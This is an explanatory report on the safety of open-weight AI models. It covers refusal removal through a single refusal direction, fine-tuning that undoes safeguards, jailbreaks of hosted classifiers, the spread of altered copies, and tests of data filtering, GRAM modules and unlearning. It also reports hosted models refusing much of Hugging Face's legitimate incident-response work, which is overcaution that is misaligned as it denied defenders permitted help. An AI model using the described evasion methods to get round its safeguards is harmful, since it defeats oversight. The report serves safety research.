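Interpretability can therefore help operators control what their users do, but not what the operators themselves do. A university can monitor the open model it runs for its students, but a student who downloads the same model becomes the operator as well as the user. Even a probe that catches 99.9% of harmful requests gives no protection if the student doesn't run it.

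This limit matters most for deliberate misuse. An operator usually wants to know if its own model is deceiving it or contains a backdoor, and open weights help because the operator can train a probe on the model's activations. A customer of a hosted model normally has to rely on whatever monitoring the developer provides.

Steering has the same limit, because whoever runs the software can switch it off. Goodfire, for example, once offered a hosted service called Ember that let customers steer models. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* says that the company removed features associated with harmful content from the service and filtered its inputs and outputs. Those restrictions applied to customers because Goodfire ran the software, and would not apply to someone steering a downloaded model. A developer could instead build a fixed change into the weights before release, but other people could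 alter it, as they can alter refusal training.

### Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place

A language model acquires most of its knowledge before refusal training, which rewards it for declining certain requests. The model can learn to decline them without losing any of that knowledge.

Each token in a model's answer depends on those before it, so an answer that begins "I can't help" will usually continue as a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training can often produce apparent refusal mainly by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens. Researchers call this shallow alignment.

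Suppose that a model begins its answer to a dangerous question with a refusal 5% of the time before this training and 99% of the time afterwards. The model may still contain all the information it had before, since these percentages only measure how often it refuses. A tester who only reads the answers could mistake the refusals for a lack of knowledge.

Studies of models' internals support this distinction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites research in which later training changed the direction associated with refusal but kept the representations of knowledge. Models also seem to represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found that a model can still represent a request as harmful while it answers. A probe for harmful requests might therefore still work on a copy that no longer refuses, but whoever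 hosts that copy would have to choose to use it.

The interpretability paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that refusal in many open models depends on a single direction in the model's internal representations, which people can disable. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including declining dangerous requests and saying that a task was beyond the model's abilities. It found that each kind had its own direction, but all shared a common core.

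People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on data that seem harmless can make a model less safe. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents should therefore test the model's refusals again, even if the original model passed every test.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards in any model. On this view, tamper resistance can only make this harder. Some developers try to remove dangerous material before release, because there would be less to extract from a model that never learned it.

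### What the number of altered copies shows

In October 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under one label for models altered to stop refusing requests, according to CBS News. WXXI News had reported over 6,000 in May, and about 600 in 2024. The practice has spread partly because it now takes much less time and expertise. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers about two million models on the site, so 8,000 would be only 0.4% of the 2025 total.

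The count is also a poor measure of how many different altered models exist. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs searched more widely and found 3,471 altered originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. About 30% of these uploads were originals. At that rate, the 8,000 results would include about 2,400 different altered models. These figures are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to classify the uploads and did not have people check its classifications.

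Other counts include models that nobody altered. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 models without proper safeguards. The most downloaded, an early Mistral model with more than 19 million downloads, had no such safeguards to begin with.

These numbers don't measure harm. Many of the altered models are small. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters, less than 1% as many as Ergo. People also have legitimate reasons to use models that don't refuse, such as security research or simulating a terrorist attack for police training. 10a Labs found 1,643 public applications that used or recommended such models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. It judged the applications by their apparent purpose, which doesn't show that they harmed anyone.

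To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know what people did with the models and whether they could have done the same without them, for instance with a search engine. One copy used by a skilled person might lead to more harm than thousands that nobody uses, and public counts miss private copies. The evidence of harm is much stronger for synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making them.

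### Why nobody can undo a release

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. If someone discovered a serious flaw in such a model two months after its release, people could already have downloaded it six million times. Many of those downloads would be repeats, but OpenAI could not change the copies that people had kept.

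A developer can publish a description of a flaw in an open model along with corrected weights, but each person who has a copy must decide whether to replace it. Most honest users will want a correction that protects them, but someone who uses the model to cause harm will keep the old version if the correction makes that harder. Disclosure is also a dilemma, because describing the flaw may help people exploit copies that nobody has updated. The developer of a hosted model can fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

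Corrections also have to pass through other people's changes. Suppose that one company fine-tunes an open model and another then fine-tunes the result. If the original developer issues a correction, both companies have to repeat their work with the new weights. Even if each does so 80% of the time, then:

*chance that the correction reaches the final model = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64*

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face were of models that people had altered in at least two successive rounds.

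Withdrawing the original upload does little about copies elsewhere. 10a Labs found that altered models remained available after the original uploads disappeared because other people had repackaged and posted them on other accounts and sites. Lin and colleagues found a third of the models they identified on at least one of five other platforms. Because copies can be in many countries, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the risks of open models as a shared interest of governments. AISI still sees some value in withdrawal because it slows the spread, and a developer can reduce demand for the old model by releasing a safer and better one.

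A model can also become more capable after its weights are released. People may fine-tune it, connect it to new tools or find better ways to make it reason. Casper and colleagues note that such changes can take a model well beyond its advertised abilities. A developer that judges a model safe to release is therefore also predicting what people will be able to do with it years later.

### Hosted models can fail too

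Keeping the weights private doesn't make a model safe. People regularly jailbreak hosted models by finding prompts that get past the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers of an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers found four jailbreaks that worked on all the test questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Experts outside the official test later found such jailbreaks for a stronger version, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune a model, and researchers have used this to weaken safeguards without having the weights.

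A jailbreak can make a model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The researchers warn that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that lower performance less.

Someone who stole a hosted model's weights could also run the model without the developer's filters or logs, like anyone who downloads an open model. But a theft gives the weights to one group, at least at first, rather than to everyone. Publishing only part of a model may not preserve these safeguards. Casper and colleagues discuss releases in which the developer keeps some layers on its own servers, and say that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to keep back to make reconstruction impractical.

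People can get past refusal training on both hosted and open models, but with the weights they can remove it permanently and don't have to find a new jailbreak when the developer blocks the old one. Releasing the weights makes a larger difference to vetting, logs, classifiers and monitors. An attacker has to deceive or evade these safeguards on a hosted service, but can run an open model without them.

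Developers who release a model's weights also lose the ability to correct or withdraw the copies that other people run. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic redeployed its hosted model Fable 5 worldwide, gave more detail about its cyber safeguards and proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can respond to a serious jailbreak by updating its classifiers for every user at once or suspending access while it works on a solution.

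## Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

Open weights clearly help interpretability researchers, because most of their methods require access to the weights. It is less clear whether openness helps defenders more than attackers overall. That depends on the kind of attack and, above all, on how quickly defenders can fix the weaknesses that both sides find.

### What researchers gain from open weights

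A hosted model usually returns only text, so outsiders cannot use white-box methods on it and have to trust what the developer reports about the model's internals.

Having only chat access to a model seriously limits outside audits. In AISI's game about sandbagging, the blue team got its best results by training the suspect models further, which an auditor cannot do through an ordinary chat service. An auditor who has the weights can do this and can also run every black-box test. Having the weights doesn't guarantee a better result, since the best tools in AuditBench used only text, but it gives the auditor more ways to check a suspicion.

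Researchers can also share tools for open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the company's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. To make these tools, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Few university groups could afford to repeat this work, but anyone can download the results.

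The collection covers the base and chat-tuned versions of each model. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team that made it, researchers can choose between SAEs with about 16,000 features and SAEs with about 262,000 for every layer. The team recommends the larger SAEs for finding features linked to a particular behaviour. It suggests the smaller ones for attribution graphs, because tracing circuits through the larger ones can take a lot of computing power.

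Other groups build on tools like these. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced free code that produces attribution graphs for open models. Its developers used the code to study multi-step reasoning in two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. The Gemma graphs, which anyone can explore on Neuronpedia, use transcoders from Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope project, so a student can trace a circuit without training anything.

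The Jacobian lens spread in the same way. Anthropic developed it on Claude, then released the code and worked with Neuronpedia on a demonstration that uses open models. In one example, a user asks Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens's top reading is "spiders". Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion weights. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have published their improved lens with a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains lenses for eight models, with a companion set for DeepSeek.

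Public tools let outsiders check claims about closed models, at least indirectly. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". Claude then said the passage was in French but still continued it in Spanish. Nanda reproduced on an open model some of Anthropic's findings about the lens, which is evidence that those findings aren't peculiar to Claude.

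Independent work can also correct explanations that looked sound. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a square. One team explained how the networks did this, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. If no other team had been able to study such networks, the first explanation might not have been corrected.

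Openness also benefits closed models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), their developers frequently adopt techniques and safeguards that researchers first developed on open models.

### What weights alone don't provide

The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that developers can publish weights without the full training code or data. Some kinds of research are impossible without these. For instance, the tool OLMoTrace searches a model's training data for passages that match its answers word for word, so it works only with access to that data.

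Developers also rarely publish checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. A researcher who finds a circuit in the finished model may want to know when it formed and whether it did so gradually or suddenly. Without checkpoints, the researcher can find out only by training a similar model, which is practical for small networks but not for large ones.

A further problem is that the most detailed public tools cover only small models. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers at once, but only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion weights. Barez and colleagues report that training such transcoders for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one AI chip. Suppose it takes 2,000, and that the cost rises in proportion to the number of weights. For Ergo,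 which has 1.1 trillion:

*2,000 × 1,100 / 9 ≈ 244,000 GPU-hours*

That is 28 years for one chip, or about ten days for 1,000 chips. The actual time could be much longer, because larger models have more layers to connect and probably need more features. A wealthy company might still pay for the computation, but most outside researchers could not, even though Ergo's weights are public.

Researchers therefore often study a small open model and hope the results apply to larger ones. The evidence that they do is mixed. Andy Xu trained a natural language autoencoder for a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion weights. Neuronpedia found the autoencoder surprisingly good on simple concepts but could not reproduce more complex results, such as seeing the model plan a line of poetry. The small model may not plan ahead, or the autoencoder may have failed to describe the plan. But Cammarata reports similar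 results about neurons in models as different in size as Qwen3-32B and Kimi K3.

Methods probably carry over from small models to large ones better than specific findings. Someone who can find a circuit in a small model has a reasonable way to look for one in a large model, but the large model may not contain the same circuit. The release of models as large as Ergo helps because researchers can now test their methods on models much closer in size to the leading closed ones.

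### The same knowledge can protect or alter a model

The experiment with the Spanish passage also shows why interpretability is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. They can monitor the model by reading "Spanish" from its activations, or change what it does by replacing "Spanish" with "French". Barez and colleagues point out that methods for correcting a false fact in a model can equally insert one, and that steering can cause harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it.

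Normally only the developer can apply such a finding to a hosted model, but anyone with the equipment and skill can apply it to an open-weight one. At one byte per weight, Ergo needs 1,100 gigabytes of memory just to hold its weights, or 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats well-resourced groups as the main source of misuse risk for the largest open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated attackers are a concern. But once one skilled person has altered a model and shared the copy, others need only the equipment to run it.

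*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), which presents a way to trace the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt, argues that it adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do. The method can't be used on a closed model without access to its internals. Someone could in principle use the paper's findings to alter the circuits behind an open model's safeguards, but simpler methods already work.

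This argument is reasonable for a method that mainly produces explanations, but it doesn't apply to every finding. After researchers found that refusal in many open models depends largely on a single direction, others used the result to make altered copies that no longer refuse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, whose providers have more control and can monitor attempts. Attacks, as well as safeguards, can therefore pass from open models to closed ones.

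### Should researchers publish what they find?

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn argued in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* that interpretability research usually does more good than harm. He borrowed the idea of a defender's advantage from biosecurity. Scientists who create a more dangerous virus to develop a vaccine against it add a certain danger and may never get the vaccine. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses, or better ventilation, protects people without creating a new threat.

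Hobbhahn thinks interpretability is more like ventilation. Researchers can study a model without making it more capable, and they can examine it during training, before anyone uses it. If they discover that it is dangerous, the developer can act immediately, for instance by turning it off. Someone who wants to use the same discovery to build a more capable model still has to work out how. Hobbhahn also considers a detailed understanding of models almost essential for making them safe, whereas developers can make them more capable by trial and error.

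He was mainly considering the risk that safety research might speed up AI progress. His argument is weaker for misuse of open models. Someone who wants to alter a downloaded model may need to do very little extra work once the relevant mechanism is public. And a developer who learns that an open model is dangerous can't turn off other people's copies.

Hobbhahn also made exceptions. He thought that understanding one specific phenomenon might give defenders almost no advantage, and gave the example of Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later learns the general rule. He worried that the work could eventually help developers train models faster, though he believed Nanda was right to publish it. Nanda replied that this kind of research worried him least, because it concerned toy models far from the most advanced systems. Hobbhahn suggested sharing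 riskier results with a select group or keeping them private by default.

One reader wanted much more secrecy and proposed keeping interpretability research in an encrypted or offline library. The reader argued that future AI systems will probably learn from everything on the internet, so a dangerous system would know how any published tool worked and how to manipulate it.

Barez and colleagues similarly write that capable models may learn to represent information in ways that resist published methods, which could start an arms race between models and the people who inspect them. But secrecy might not prevent this, because training can also reward a model for hiding something from an unpublished tool. Keeping methods secret would also deprive outside researchers of the tools they need to check developers' claims.

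In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues accept that interpretability is dual-use but reject this as a reason to restrict the research. They argue that openness lets other people repeat experiments and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden. They still want researchers to consider the possible harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold some of these analyses. They also want researchers who find a weakness in a deployed model to work with its developer to fix it before publishing.

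That last recommendation works much better for hosted models, because a fix to an open model doesn't reach every copy. Researchers therefore have reason to be more careful with a specific weakness in an open model, although outsiders are most likely to find weaknesses in open models.

The survey also recommends testing safeguards against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work. This is the only realistic test for safeguards in open weights, because attackers can study the weights directly, and a safeguard that depends on nobody publishing its mechanism is unlikely to last.

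A sensible policy would be to publish general methods freely and be more cautious with detailed accounts of particular safeguards. This would not settle every case. The discovery about refusal, for example, was a basic result about the workings of many models, but it was also specific enough for people to use.

### The industry letter of July 2026

The dispute became public in the summer of 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Twenty-five companies and organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July, a letter that urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News later reported that more than 70 companies had signed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier AI company that had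 declined.

The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of open weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. In their view, open models let many teams find and fix weaknesses, while closed ones can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. They also warned that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

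The letter compares open models with open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve, but the comparison is only partly convincing. A programmer can find a mistake in source code by reading it, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. Thousands of people inspecting a model will find hidden flaws only if they have tools that work, so this part of the companies' argument depends on progress in interpretability. The comparison also works better for flaws that harm a model's users than for misuse, because people who misuse a model won't want it corrected.

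Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models, and Hugging Face, which also signed the letter, hosts the models. Closed-model companies stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of their open competitors, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out two days before the letter. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that such scrutiny could lead to rules that protect the largest companies.

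### How Hugging Face used an open model

The best evidence for the companies' argument came from the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. OpenAI's agents had left a log of more than 17,000 actions. At one minute per action, a person would need about seven weeks of full-time work to examine the whole log. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to do this faster.

They first tried commercial hosted models, but the work required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked many of these requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

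The Hugging Face team then ran GLM-5.2, the open model from Z.ai, on its own servers, so the attack data and the stolen credentials never had to leave the company. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents helped the staff reconstruct what happened, identify which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

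This shows that an open model can be useful to a defender in an emergency, even if it is weaker than the best closed models. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need it. But it also said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read logs and did not need to study the model's internals, so the case is stronger evidence for broad access to capable models than for open interpretability research. It also may not apply to defenders such as a small hospital, which might lack Hugging Face's skilled staff and powerful computers.

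The attackers did not depend on open weights. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it was testing its own closed models with reduced refusals and without the classifiers it normally uses to block dangerous cyber activity. This supports the companies' claim that closed models can also cause serious harm, but we can't infer from it how much damage attackers could do with open models, or whether defenders would keep up.

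A provider could also solve part of the problem without releasing weights. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for cyber defence. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme earlier, it might not have needed an open model to get past the safeguards. It would still have had to send sensitive data to another company and rely on that company to keep granting access.

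### Amodei's reply and the example of biology

Amodei published Anthropic's answer a few days after the letter. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that the company had never advocated banning open weights. He agreed that open models increase competition and give customers more control. But he rejected the idea that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely".

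Amodei's example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic, using materials that are easy to get. Defenders would then have to develop a vaccine or treatment, manufacture it and deliver it to very large numbers of people. He expects this to take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines.

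The two sides were partly talking about different dangers, since the letter's main example of defence was cybersecurity. A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose that a company's software has 100 flaws and that an attacker without AI would find 5 of them. Then a developer releases an open model that can find 90, and both the company and the attacker use it:

*flaws the attacker can use = 90 × (1 − share repaired before the attack)*

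If the company repairs 95% of the flaws in time, the attacker can use 4.5 on average, slightly fewer than before the release. If it repairs only half, the attacker can use 45, nine times as many as before. The company has to repair about 94% to be as safe as it was before. If the company alone had the model, it would be safer than before no matter what share of the flaws it repaired, at least until attackers got a similar model.

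Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within hours and send the update to millions of machines automatically, although many organisations are slow to install it. In a fast pandemic, a defence that takes years would protect almost nobody in time. Openness could therefore help defenders in cybersecurity, at least where fixes are quick, and still help attackers more in biology. Hobbhahn's comparison with ventilation suggests that protection that is prepared in advance and works against many diseases would reduce this advantage.

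The answer also depends on the model's size. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that some of the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face are about 400 times as large as others, and argues against assessing such different models as a single category. A small model that cannot help with a serious attack can still be very useful for research into how networks compute. The case for releasing such a model is strong, whichever side is right about the most capable models.

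*Beyond the Binary* also warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far does not prove open models are safe. Most experience so far is with weaker models, so it is poor evidence of what attackers could do with stronger ones. Amodei wants developers to settle such questions by testing capable models before release. The result would also depend on how quickly defenders can respond, and neither Amodei nor the companies gave figures for that.

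## Can dangerous knowledge be removed before release, and can the removal be checked?

Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of an open model by filtering it out of the training data, or by confining it to a part of the network that they delete before release. Training a finished model to forget is much less reliable, because the knowledge often remains in the model and only stops appearing in its outputs. Interpretability methods can detect knowledge that remains, but no existing test can certify that a model has lost it for good.

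### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

Unlike refusal training, unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. But if a model fails a test of that knowledge after unlearning, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be there while something in the network blocks its use.

A simplified network shows why the difference matters. Suppose that its score for the right answer to a question is:

*score = g × k*

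Here *k* is how strongly the network has learned a fact, and *g* is a gate shared by all the facts. The network has learned 1,000 facts with *k* = 4, and *g* is 1, so every score is 4. A developer then applies unlearning, which sets *g* and therefore every score to 0, but the 1,000 values of *k* are still in the weights. If someone trains the network on 10 of the facts, the training can raise their scores by raising *g*, which also raises the scores of the other 990.

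A network that never saw the facts scores 0 because every *k* is 0. Training it on 10 facts raises only those 10 values of *k*, so a person who wants the network to know all 1,000 has to find and teach all 1,000. This is why only knowledge that is absent from the weights is likely to remain unavailable after people change them.

In real networks, learning some facts can help a model guess others. Deeb and Roger therefore designed a test in which an attacker gets some of the supposedly removed facts and tries to recover others that can't be guessed from them. If the attacker succeeds, the model must have kept those facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites this study among many in which fine-tuning undid earlier protections within several hundred steps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests this happens because training doesn't arrange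 a network in a way that lets a developer remove one subject precisely.

Defences meant to preserve refusal have a similar record. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open models and found that the defences developers can build in before release largely failed when people altered the models.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, at AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learns dangerous knowledge. They studied a harmless stand-in for that knowledge so that they could publish their data and results. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) had already provided such a stand-in, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover background that someone might need to develop a weapon, but leave out sensitive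 details. The biology part has about 1,200 questions with four answers each, so random guessing would score about 25%.

The filter works in two stages:

1. A keyword search looks for about 6,000 terms that are common in papers on dangerous biology and rare elsewhere. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data.
2. A small language model, which the researchers trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, checks the rest. It removes those that it judges to contain the target knowledge and keeps the others, such as ordinary biology papers.

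The keyword search cleared about 92% of the documents in the main phase of training, so only the remaining 8% or so went to the slower second stage. The whole process took a day and a half on 80 chips, and the second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The final phase, covering the last 50 billion tokens, included more specialised text. In this phase, the keyword search flagged about 94 of every 1,000 documents. The "strong" filter removed all 94, while the "weak" filter also used the second stage and removed about 50. In the main phase, both filters removed everything the keyword search flagged. The researchers also trained a model with the same design and settings on unfiltered data, so they could attribute differences in the results to the filter.

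The unfiltered model answered about half the biology questions correctly, and the filtered models did little better than guessing. Filtering hardly changed scores on general tests, although the strong filter slightly lowered one. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the project, says the researchers were surprised that they could remove so much harmless text with so little loss in performance. They concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

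The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best defences that developers can add after training. Circuit breaking changes the model so that harmful text produces activations at right angles to the original ones, which disrupts the model's processing of that text. It is designed to leave the activations for harmless text unchanged.

| Test | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
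|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, no tampering | Close to guessing | Also a low score |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text | No improvement | The protection breaks down |
| Fine-tuning on the target biology papers | Improves, but stays below the unfiltered model | Soon matches the unfiltered model |
| The prompt contains the information needed | Almost as good as the unfiltered model | Much lower score |

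The fine-tuning on biology papers lasted up to 10,000 steps and used 300 million tokens. This was a demanding test because experts had written the questions from similar papers. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as defences added after pretraining. The result for Wikipedia text shows that people can accidentally remove circuit breaking, just as they can accidentally weaken refusals.

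But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the number used in the original training. EleutherAI claims only that filtering makes the knowledge harder to recover, and doesn't expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited training on good data. The group hopes that filtering is enough to stop people who have little suitable data.

The last row of the table shows that filtering gives little protection when the prompt supplies the missing information. The researchers had Claude write questions about the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered model could only guess without the abstract, but with it did nearly as well as a model that had learned the subject, because it could still read and reason about biology. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes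 from. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, but no defence the researchers tested withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt.

### Storing knowledge in a part that developers can delete

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer would have to train two models to give vetted virologists one with advanced knowledge of virology and everyone else one without it. This would be extremely expensive for the largest models.

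In December 2025, Anthropic published research on a possible solution, selective gradient masking, which sets aside some of a network's weights as removable. When the training text is dangerous, the method updates only those weights, so the dangerous knowledge should collect there. According to an online summary, *selective gradient masking*, restoring the knowledge took seven times as much retraining as after traditional unlearning.

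Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this idea further in July 2026. They work mainly at the company AE Studio and collaborated with Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer adds extra neurons to the MLP in every layer and divides them into modules, one for each kind of dual-use knowledge.
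2. When the training text is general, the model learns from it in the usual way. The training software sometimes switches on a random module, so that the model will work well on ordinary text whichever modules it has later.
3. When the text is about virology, the model uses both its general weights and the virology module to predict the next token. The module learns from such text more often than the general weights do, and the software can freeze the general weights completely.
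4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module and publishes the rest, or keeps the module in a hosted version for trusted users.

Take one number in the output of an MLP that processes a virology text:

*output = contribution of general neurons + contribution of virology module*

Suppose the best prediction requires an output of 5. The general neurons already supply 2 because the model has learned ordinary biology from other texts, so the module learns to supply the remaining 3. When the developer deletes the module, the output falls to 2, and the model still has what it learned from the other texts.

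The researchers first tested GRAM on two million children's stories with labels for 48 topics, such as aliens. They gave each of four topics its own module in a model with 26 million parameters. When they deleted a topic's module, the model predicted stories on that topic about as well as a model trained without those stories.

They then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as leaving that subject out of the training data, and didn't noticeably harm general performance. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible models.

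The researchers fine-tuned the models on malicious data to see whether the knowledge would come back. GRAM and a simpler alternative both resisted recovery about as well as filtering. In the alternative, a developer trains a model on filtered data and then teaches it each dangerous subject through a small removable add-on called a LoRA adapter. A model treated with an unlearning method called MaxEnt recovered almost to the level of one that had learned everything, so MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

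LoRA has two disadvantages. When the researchers switched on several adapters at once, performance fell on every subject, whereas GRAM's modules worked well together. LoRA also needs accurate labels, as does filtering. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, both methods treated the unlabelled text as general, so the main network learned the dangerous parts. GRAM kept all its modules switched on for unlabelled text, and the relevant module still learned much of the dangerous material. In this test, GRAM removed the knowledge better than filtering. This matters because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

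Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They scored each model by how much of its training a complete model needed to perform equally well. A score of 0.2 for virology means that the model without the module does only as well as the complete model did after 20% of its training. GRAM matched filtering at every size. On this measure, removal became more effective as the models grew, and fine-tuning restored less of the knowledge.

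The results are preliminary, and Roland and colleagues state that nobody has applied GRAM to Anthropic's production models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company isn't sure it ever will. The researchers still have to work out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, as any chatbot must.

GRAM would suit open releases well because people who download the model would not receive the deleted module and could not switch it back on. AE Studio (2026) announced that Amodei had named the research in his July post as a possible way to make open models safer. However, filtering would be simpler for a developer that plans only an open release. GRAM is most useful to a developer that also wants to offer the complete model to trusted customers, and that developer would have to protect the deleted modules from theft.

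### What neurons reveal about unlearning

In 2024, Li and colleagues published their questions together with RMU, an unlearning method that lowered a model's score on them and largely preserved its other abilities. Scale AI helped develop the test, and its head at the time, Alexandr Wang, said a sufficiently low score made it "very likely" that a system was safe, according to TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge*. A low score supports that conclusion only if it means the model lacks the knowledge.

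In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap checked this in 23 public models that other researchers had trained to forget the material behind the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. The models appeared to have forgotten it, as their scores had fallen towards 25%. Their general abilities were mostly intact.

A multiple-choice test usually records only which letter the model picks. Shone and Dunlap also compared how probable the model found the text of each answer. Suppose that B is correct:

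| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the letter | 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| Relative probability of the answer's text | 20% | 45% | 20% | 15% |

This model gets the question wrong on the standard test but still ranks the text of the right answer first. A model with no relevant knowledge would do so about a quarter of the time if the wording contained no clues. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that 14 of the 23 models ranked the right answer first for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

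Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after unlearning, which helped to explain how the models could know the answers and still fail the test. With the methods that did best on the standard test, some neurons became 20 to 100 times as active on cybersecurity text but stayed weakly active on other text. These neurons added noise that disrupted the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, because a particular subject triggers the change in behaviour.

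With other methods, the model still seemed to compute the right answer in its middle layers, then suppressed it near the end. These methods also did more damage to the model's processing of unrelated text.

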